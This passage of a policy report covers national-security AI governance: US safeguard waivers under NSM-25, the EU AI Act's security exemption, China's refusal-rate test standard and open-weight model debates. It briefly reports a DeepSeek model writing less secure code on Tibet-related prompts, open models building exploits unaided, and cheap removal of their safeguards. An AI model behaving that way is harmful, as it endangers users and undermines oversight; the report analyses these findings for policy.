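Some of these bans added little, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing speech, which agencies already could not do. Others only set conditions, so an agency could use AI to estimate casualties if it tested the system and supervised it properly. The nuclear rule and the rule on immigration decisions were firmer.

"High-impact" uses were legal but needed safeguards. They included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, influencing an immigration decision, work on dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that could spread or rewrite itself without supervision. Autonomous weapons stayed under an existing Pentagon directive. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic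 conditions, check for unlawful bias and train its operators. If the agency could not see the data behind a commercial model, it had to get an adequate description of the data from the supplier. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for example if the safeguard would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

The publication requirements were much weaker than the safeguards. Agencies had to publish any categories they added to the prohibited and high-impact lists, unless the additions were classified. Department heads had to publish the number of waivers granted and still active. Oversight officials had to report at least once a year and release as much of the report as classification allowed. The annual inventory of high-impact uses, with the risks of each, went to the president's national security adviser. The public might therefore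 have learned how many active waivers the Pentagon had, but not which systems they covered or which safeguards had been waived.

### Whether the riskiest uses became the least visible

Civil-liberties groups had warned about this before the memorandum came out. A joint letter that the Brennan Center (2024) published in July praised the civilian rules but complained that, despite pledges of transparency, little was known about the security agencies' AI. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the exemption could hide some of the uses with the gravest consequences, such as deciding whom to watch, whom to search at an airport and whom to kill. It also argued that publicity is more necessary for security systems than for ordinary ones, because people affected by secret surveillance rarely know about it and so can't complain to a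 court or a newspaper.

The paper also described the legal definition of a national-security system as too vague. The definition might cover everything from military targeting to immigration enforcement, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security do both security work and ordinary policing. The FBI used AI to process and score tips from callers and social media, but its published privacy assessment of the system did not mention AI.

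The government's case for secrecy is strongest for operational details. If an agency reveals which signals lead its software to flag a suspect, suspects can avoid them. The framework also referred to protecting sources and methods, which matters because a description of training data can show what the agency has intercepted. But these reasons do not justify hiding the general rules. The Just Security article proposed publishing policies, legal opinions and basic facts about each system, with summaries where redaction would make a document unreadable. It gave the example of the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance, whose significant opinions the government must review for release. The government has released many of them with only the operational passages removed.

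The framework adopted part of this programme, requiring inventories and annual oversight reports, and its safeguards resembled the civilian ones. The security agencies therefore had substantial rules on paper, but the critics were right that the public could see less of their systems. A civilian agency had to publicly list a system for sorting benefit claims, while a system that helped put people on a terrorist watchlist could appear only in a document sent to the White House.

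The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that the government would classify training data and order companies to keep their algorithms secret (EFF, 2024). Companies already disclosed little about their models, and the memorandum encouraged security agencies to use those models. EFF was making a prediction, and NSM-25 gave no such order. The risk is plausible, though, because the same commercial model may serve both an intelligence agency and a bank, and secrecy about one use could limit what outsiders learn about the other.

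### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former lawyer for Biden's National Security Council, named this combination the "double black box". She explained in Just Security that the algorithms are black boxes and that agencies use them inside operations that are already secret. Outsiders cannot see the operation, and even insiders may be unable to say why the system gave its answer.

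The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, describes the consequences of secret government uses of AI. A government lawyer can question a human analyst about the grounds for a target, but cannot easily find out which factors an algorithm used or whether a contractor trained it on unlawfully collected data. Senior officials may approve tools they do not understand. When a strike kills the wrong people, secrecy can conceal which agency was responsible, and it is harder to identify who made the mistake because many people helped build the AI. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

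Because much of the information has to stay secret, Deeks looks for "secrecy surrogates" who can check the agencies on the public's behalf. The traditional surrogates are congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers. In a 2020 article, she added technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies. She has also proposed changes inside the agencies and a new role for Congress.

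Her most practical proposal is for lawyers, ethicists and military or intelligence operators to work closely with the engineers while they build and test a system. This would not require sharing secrets with outsiders, and a lawyer who is present early can ask for records of the training data before it is too late to change them. It would help put the Pentagon's "traceable" principle into practice. However, it would not show why a large language model produced a particular output, and everyone involved would still answer to the agency that wanted the tool.

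In 2023 Deeks suggested that Congress regulate high-risk national-security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires a written decision by the president and notice to the intelligence committees. Requiring a signature would help with accountability by attaching a name to the decision. The comparison is imperfect because covert actions are separate operations, while an AI tool may be used in thousands of routine judgements. A statute could therefore require approval for each kind of use, and the framework's high-impact list would have been a reasonable start. But notice helps only if lawmakers understand what they receive. Deeks doubts that they do, and Senator Rounds's complaint about the classified annex on AI shows that some who might benefit from the information cannot read it.

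Courts depend on what agencies tell them. Deeks recalls that intelligence officials once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the surveillance court. Such mistakes will probably become more common with systems that even their operators cannot explain.

Companies have the technical knowledge that courts and Congress lack, but they may not know how a classified customer uses their model, and they have contracts to protect. Allies can refuse to share intelligence or join an operation, but they also keep secrets from the public. Whistleblowers can reveal a forbidden use, and the framework directed agencies to protect them, but they are less likely to notice a software error that is hidden from everyone. Together these substitutes could catch some illegal or incompetent uses, but officials could not learn from them whether the public would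 accept a lawful use it had never heard of.

### What survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty before Commerce had finalized its rule requiring quarterly reports. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Much of its training had probably taken place while the order was in force, so xAI may have had to report it, but outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential.

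NSM-25 lasted longer. Its framework gave agencies 180 days to begin following the safeguards, so the deadline fell in April 2025, after Biden had left office. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum "and associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old policy outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

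The new memorandum, NSPM-11, forbids the security agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It has no equivalent of the detailed prohibitions or the list of high-impact uses, and it does not require agencies to publish their waivers. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for giving agencies little idea of how to protect rights in practice. The memorandum did order a new governance policy within 90 days, consistent with the civilian rules where appropriate, and a classified annex. It also weakens technology companies as a check by directing agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on.

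Other parts of the Biden arrangements survive in altered form in December 2026. The civilian rules continue under a 2025 replacement, M-25-21, which NSPM-11 names as a model for the security agencies. The AI Safety Institute, which NSM-25 had made the centre of government model testing, is now CAISI. The government still wants early knowledge of powerful models but now relies on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 resemble those in the order he had revoked.

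## How the European Union and China wrote the goals into law, 2021 to 2026

Biden's AI policies rested on executive orders and memoranda, which his successor could and did cancel. The European Union and China wrote more durable rules. The EU's AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states, took more than three years to negotiate and entered into force on 1 August 2024. China adopted rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. In both places, developers have to tell regulators much more than they tell the public. The main difference is that the EU exempted national security from its law, while China used it as a reason to control what chatbots say.

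### How governments won the EU's security exemption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft exempted AI systems for exclusively military purposes but had no equivalent exemption for national security. To become law, the proposal needed approval from the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers and ambassadors represent member governments.

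France led the campaign for a wider exemption. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reconstructs the campaign from more than 100 documents about closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors. In November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the armed forces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

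The governments had a reasonable legal argument for the exemption, since the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and international law already governs the use of lethal force. Critics mostly objected to its breadth. According to Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, Parliament and the Commission offered a compromise that would only restate the treaty's division of powers, but most governments, notably France and Germany, reportedly blocked it. Amnesty warned that the Council's version would make national security "a largely rights-free zone". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, writing in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), feared that agencies could bring back, for security purposes, systems that the Act bans everywhere else.

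By autumn 2023 the exemption was one of the last obstacles to a deal. Negotiators had failed to agree on the Act's scope in early October. On 24 November Spain, which chaired the Council, told the other governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept their wording. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set out a compromise that would split the text into one passage on member states' powers over public and national security and another exempting military and defence activities.

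The last round of talks began on 6 December. An official who took part recalled that the negotiators, exhausted after working all night, started on the Act's list of banned practices at six in the morning. The agreement of 8 December gave the governments most of what they wanted on security. A source in Parliament later told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over security "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

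### What Article 2(3) exempts

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* gives the final wording of the exemption, which has three parts:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body does so.
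- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if people in the EU use the output exclusively for those purposes.

The Commission's draft exempted AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The governments kept the word "exclusively" but extended the exemption to defence and national security. The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not on who operates it, so a private contractor can benefit as well as an intelligence agency.

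The AI Act's national-security exemption, Article 2(3), may conflict with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) cites a 2020 case brought by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The court held that the national-security exception covers only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies when a state makes private companies take part. Article 2(3) disregards that distinction. The court could therefore narrow the exemption, but only after somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a security agency has used AI on them.

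The 2020 ruling also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Public security, which the AI Act does cover, involves many of the same threats. The court said that a threat to national security has to be grave and either present or foreseeable, unlike the general and permanent risk of tensions and serious crime. Vogiatzoglou notes that a developer cannot apply this distinction when it puts a product on the market, because nobody yet knows what threat the customer will face.

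Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests or political demonstrations by citing national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told them that this reading goes too far, because an exemption from one law does not make a practice legal and national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. EU data-protection law also still applies when, for example, the agency's data came from an internet provider. Ekker is right about the law, and few ordinary demonstrations would meet the court's definition. But the police make the initial judgement. If they decide that the exemption applies, the Act no longer requires them to register the system or assess its effect on rights, steps that might have alerted somebody to a mistake.

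The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, made a similar choice in its 2024 convention on AI. Article 3 lets states exclude national-security activities from the convention, though their other obligations under international law still apply. Vogiatzoglou finds this especially hard to justify because the organisation's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such general exclusion. The European Convention still binds every EU state, so a person whose rights were violated by a secret AI system could rely on it, but not on the more detailed duties in the AI convention.

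### Who learns what about a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes the models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers owe different information to three audiences:

- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content the developer used for training.
- Companies that build products on the model get documentation of its capabilities and limitations. The developer may protect its trade secrets.
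- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets a technical file if it asks for one. The file describes how the developer trained and tested the model and gives the results. National authorities can also obtain it.

The public summary therefore covers a model's training data but not its capabilities. If a developer found that its model could break into well-defended networks, Article 53 would require the developer to record the finding in the technical file but not to publish it.

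Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical file or the documentation for other companies if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still publish the public summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Epoch AI estimates that both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B exceed the Act's threshold.

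artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out further duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find flaws, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against hackers. Mandatory evaluation fills the main gap in Biden's order, which did not require any safety tests.

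*Article 78* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires officials who receive this information to keep much of it confidential, to protect trade secrets, inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and "public and national security interests". They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert hospitals and banks to a dangerous model without releasing the test that revealed the danger. But the article does not say when secrecy about a finding should end.

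The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Outside experts drafted it, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its standard form for documenting a model marks which entries go to companies that build on the model and which go only to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this information but does not require them to.

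For systemic-risk models, the code requires two more documents. A framework explains how the company will judge and limit dangerous abilities in general, and a model report applies the framework to a particular model. The AI Office receives both, while the public gets summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove passages from the summaries that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This resembles the reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues, in which the level of detail depends on the recipient. The weakness of the code's approach is that the company decides what to remove, although the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

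OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its alternative way of complying is adequate, which will probably take more work.

### One model sold to a hospital, a police force and an army

Suppose a European developer sells the same language model to three customers. A hospital uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, a police force uses it to judge how reliable evidence is, and an army uses it to pick out possible targets from intercepted messages.

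The EU AI Act applies fully when a hospital uses an AI model for emergency triage. It treats triage as a high-risk use, so the company that turns the model into a triage tool must manage the tool's risks, keep records and register it in a public EU database. To meet these duties, the company relies on documentation that the model's developer must provide under Article 53. A public hospital must also assess how the tool could affect patients' fundamental rights.

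Using AI to judge evidence is also high-risk, but outsiders learn less about it. Police tools for this are registered in a part of the database that the public cannot see. If the force builds the tool itself, the technical documentation stays on police premises, and under Article 78 only inspectors with a security clearance may read it. When regulators exchange confidential information about police systems, they leave out sensitive operational data. The police have to follow most of the rules, but a journalist or defence lawyer will find it hard to check whether they do.

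The Act does not apply to the army's use, even if the army buys the same product as the hospital, because the preamble, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes military use of civilian systems. The developer still has to comply because it also sells the product for civilian purposes. A separate version made only for the army would be exempt from the start. If the army later used that version to plan disaster relief, the Act would apply, and the army would have to make the system compliant.

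The national-security exemption is difficult to apply when the customer is a police force. The force might use the model to investigate both burglaries and a terrorist plot, and could claim the exemption for the plot. The software would be the same in both cases, so the regulator would have to rely on the force to say which uses were for national security.

Vogiatzoglou argues that companies supplying both civilian and security customers will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, since an army may use a compliant civilian system unchanged. A second version makes sense only if the security customer wants something the Act forbids or would make expensive. Vogiatzoglou is more persuasive in arguing that a version for security agencies alone may not be profitable. If so, many agencies will buy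 products that meet the civilian rules, although nobody can enforce those rules against the agencies.

### Enforcement after the July 2026 amendment

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers on 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify the rules. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). In December 2026, the hospital and the police force in the example therefore do not yet have to meet most of the requirements described above, but the model's developer already has to meet its own.

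According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models, and the amendment extended its AI Office's supervision to most products that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. If national authorities ask it to act on one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will.

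The same officials can now read the confidential file on a model and investigate the chatbot built on it, which should make a misleading file easier to detect. But outsiders depend even more on one office's competence. The preamble contains a request that the Commission give the office "a sufficient number" of permanent expert staff, but no budget for them.

### China's Interim Measures

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy as the Communist Party understands them. In practice, this mainly means avoiding a list of forbidden content, such as incitement to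 overthrow the socialist system or anything that harms the national image.

In China, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. If officials inspect a service, the provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithms work. The officials must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. These disclosures resemble the European technical file, but the Chinese regulator also wants to know whether the opinions in the model's output are acceptable.

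Christodorescu and colleagues describe the approach as controlling content at its source. Providers are liable for what their models write. When a model produces illegal content, the provider has to notify the authorities, suspend the service, and retrain or modify the model.

The Chinese government relaxed its rules on generative AI considerably before adopting them. The draft would have required providers to guarantee the truth of training data and output, which no developer can do. It would also have covered research and every other use of generative AI. The final Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a hospital's internal system or a factory's control software. Christodorescu and colleagues take this as evidence that the Communist Party considers AI leadership important enough to compromise on internal security.

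### A political test with pass marks

The Measures do not say how a company can show that its model upholds socialist values. A committee of the national standards body explained how in a technical document in February 2024, and then in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard kept the earlier document's main pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

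The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The other two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medicine and finance. A European regulator would recognise many of these risks.

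The provider collects its own test questions and updates them at least once a month. The set must include at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk.

| What the test covers | Minimum question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in general | 2,000 | 1,000 that people check and 1,000 that software checks | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
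| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type that people check and 10% of all data that software checks | At least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to software |

A provider must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". It should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. It must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content.

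The limit on refusals is meant to stop companies from complying by having a chatbot refuse every question about politics. Such a chatbot would never say anything forbidden, but it would be useless, and its refusals would be conspicuous. The questions it should answer therefore have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse at most 15 in a sample of 300. Because refusals are limited, the company's safest response to a question about a sensitive episode in Chinese history is often the official account, which counts as neither a refusal nor a violation.

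The pass mark for general answers is less strict than it looks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and the standard gives an insult to the state the same weight as a leaked trade secret. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 50 on subversion, a model could fail all 50 and lose only about 2.5 percentage points on average, though it would probably fail the refusal test.

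The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A good result then shows little unless the final test uses new questions, an example of Goodhart's law. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt how far the government can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

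The standard requires a service to tell ordinary users about its limitations and the personal data it collects, and to state prominently whom it suits and what it is for. This information is closer to what the end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey wanted to know than the EU's public summary of training data is. Users must also be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the setting is in a menu. But the company does not have to publish its test questions or keywords, so users cannot find out which answers the company has trained the model to avoid.

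### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. In January 2025, Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, tested DeepSeek's R1 with 1,360 prompts on sensitive subjects, and the model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure does not describe everyday conversations.

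China's political rules for AI may also affect the security of the code that models write. In November 2025 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in about 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive subject, and in about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had planned this. It suggested, but did not prove, that training the model to follow Chinese rules might have taught it to associate such words with something bad. If so, training the model for political security made its code less secure.

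None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the law. Chinese models also learn from a Chinese internet that censors have edited for decades, so a developer under no legal pressure might still produce a model with some of the same gaps. Companies may also be more cautious than the standard requires, because losing permission to operate would hurt them far more than giving an unhelpful answer. American officials worry that Chinese open-weight models will spread this behavior abroad.

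### What each approach costs

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET's translation of the standard uses "safety", but the standard's original English title uses "security". The standard's list of risks also connects the two by grouping endangering national security with violence, pornography and false information under the heading of socialist values. A model that departs from official values is therefore a security problem by definition, so the standard as written leaves little room for conflict between alignment and national security.

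China's approach has practical advantages. Developers know roughly what they have to achieve, and they must test for discrimination and privacy violations as well as dissent. But it ends the debate over whose values a model should follow, because the Party has already decided. A category such as "harming the national image" can cover true statements, which makes the model less reliable on subjects where citizens might want to check their government. The EU also restricts output, but more narrowly. Its July 2026 amendment bans AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the preamble explains at length what remains legal, such as cartoons and medical images. The United States came closer to regulating the same subjects as China in 2025, when it issued an order on political neutrality in the models its government buys.

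The EU's separation of civilian and security uses lets it write demanding civilian rules without adapting them to military needs, and the Act might not have passed without it. But people whom security agencies watch or target with AI lose the Act's protection where a mistake could harm them most, and each of the 27 governments can decide what counts as national security, at least until a court intervenes. The companies that supply these agencies also face uncertainty, because whether the Act applies to a product can change with the product's purpose.

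China's rules leave a similar gap. The Interim Measures cover only services for the public, so a ministry or the military can use a model that has never undergone the political test. Officials could ask it frank questions about Taiwan or public discontent, while the law requires the public version to give politically acceptable answers.

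## Publishing model weights, 2023 to 2026

The European and Chinese rules mostly determine who may see what information about a model. A developer that publishes the weights gives everyone the model itself. Anyone can then test it without permission, study its internal structure, retrain it for a new purpose and run it on their own computers. Most developers that publish weights still withhold the training data.

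Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes how the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Removing a published model's safeguards takes far less money and skill than building a model.

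### The case for openness and the case against

Independent research is the most important benefit for alignment. Universities and charities that can't afford to train a large model can examine a published one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Users also get a dependable product, because the provider cannot alter or withdraw their copy. A hospital can also run its copy without sending patients' records to another company.

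Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, makes the economic case for publishing weights. It argues that start-ups can build on an existing model instead of paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers can avoid depending on one supplier. Some of the signatories have an obvious interest in open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that companies need to run models themselves.

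The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many researchers working on an open model will find its flaws. The argument about defenders is persuasive, but finding flaws does not ensure that every copy is fixed because, as Shevlane and Dafoe described, nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy install a correction.

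The arguments against publishing weights concern misuse and rivalry between states. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a criminal or a foreign army. NTIA reports the argument that limiting the release of advanced weights could keep "countries of concern" from building on American models.

The debate over publishing model weights was already under way in 2023. The Soufan Center describes an open letter in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and others asked Biden to reverse parts of Executive Order 14110 that they thought would hurt open models. The order required the Commerce Department to study the publication of weights but did not prohibit it. NTIA, an agency within the department, conducted the study.

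### What a release adds

NTIA organised its study around marginal risk, the danger that releasing a model's weights adds to what would exist without the release. The agency counted a danger only if it was greater than the danger from each of three alternatives: the same kind of model with private weights, other technology such as search engines, and weights that were already public.

Suppose 100 criminal groups can carry out a certain attack with ordinary tools, and models already available for download raise the number to 130. If a developer of a better model keeps its weights private and polices its users, two more groups will evade the safeguards and gain the ability to carry out the attack. If it publishes the weights, ten more groups will gain that ability instead of two. The marginal risk of publication is then eight groups, because the other 132 would be able to carry out the attack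 anyway. The benefits of publication should also be compared with those of keeping the weights private. If hospitals can use the published model to fix security flaws that they could not have fixed with the private version, that gain might outweigh the risk from the eight groups.

This test stops a government from banning a model for providing information that people could find in any library. But small additions accumulate. If ten developers in turn publish slightly better models, and each adds eight groups, every release looks minor compared with the last, but together they add 80 groups. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

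The test also requires numbers that nobody has. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a danger may come only after the release that caused it, as NTIA itself warned.

### NTIA advises monitoring, July 2024

NTIA drew on 332 public comments, two public events and existing research. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. It also pointed out that someone with a design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

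The evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. Meta's Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details, but hacking tools had been getting easier to find for years. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase in risk from published weights might come from phishing and other ways of tricking people.

The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and consider restricting access if the risks grew. This evidence would include how long open models took to match the leading closed ones.

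That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but the plan assumed that the government could act between the warning and the release. A dangerous ability in a closed model can serve as the warning, but the government will find it much harder to act if the next developer to publish a similar model is in another country.

### The export rule and DeepSeek, 2025

In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule was mainly about advanced chips, but it would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. It did not cover published weights, because the department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also left out closed models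 weaker than the best open one, since a rival could download the better model.

A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a company in India, but not to post them for the whole world. The gap mattered little at first because, by Epoch AI's estimates, no model, open or closed, had yet crossed the threshold. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended countries placed in a lower tier.

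DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the Biden administration announced the rule. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and companies could use it for free. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* describes the release as the first time a Chinese developer had seemingly innovated ahead of most American companies.

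Before DeepSeek's R1, Americans who opposed open weights had mostly worried about what China might gain from Meta's models. After R1, restricting American weights could also leave the market for open models to Chinese companies. Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August the company published two. Official policy also shifted toward open models, which the Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged.

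In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and recommended new restrictions on exports of AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee accused DeepSeek of training on data unlawfully obtained from American companies. It also called the company's website and app a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, CyberScoop reported. That charge concerns users of DeepSeek's own service, since a company that downloads R1 can run it on American servers without sending DeepSeek any data.

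### Chinese models inside American companies

By 2026 many American companies were running Chinese models on their own systems. Two Republicans, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, began an investigation in April and released the results on 20 November. The Select Committee announced the results in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

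The chairs examined three companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only uses that cost at least $5,000.

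The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the most advanced models. The best American open model came tenth in a ranking the chairs consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading library of open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never use it. The chairs described their three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

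In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses.

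The chairs also fear depending on Chinese models, because Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best ones. Publishing weights is irreversible, which protects existing customers. China could withhold the next version, but it could not take back the one Airbnb already has.

The evidence of danger from misuse is stronger. The chairs cite assessments that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, can build complete cyber exploits without human help, and they write that users can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite public reports that the hackers who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. However, these cases are about criminals, who would still have the models if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

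The companies themselves face different risks, including faults that ordinary tests miss. For example, CrowdStrike found insecure code in the responses of DeepSeek's R1 to requests that mentioned sensitive subjects.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product
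- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

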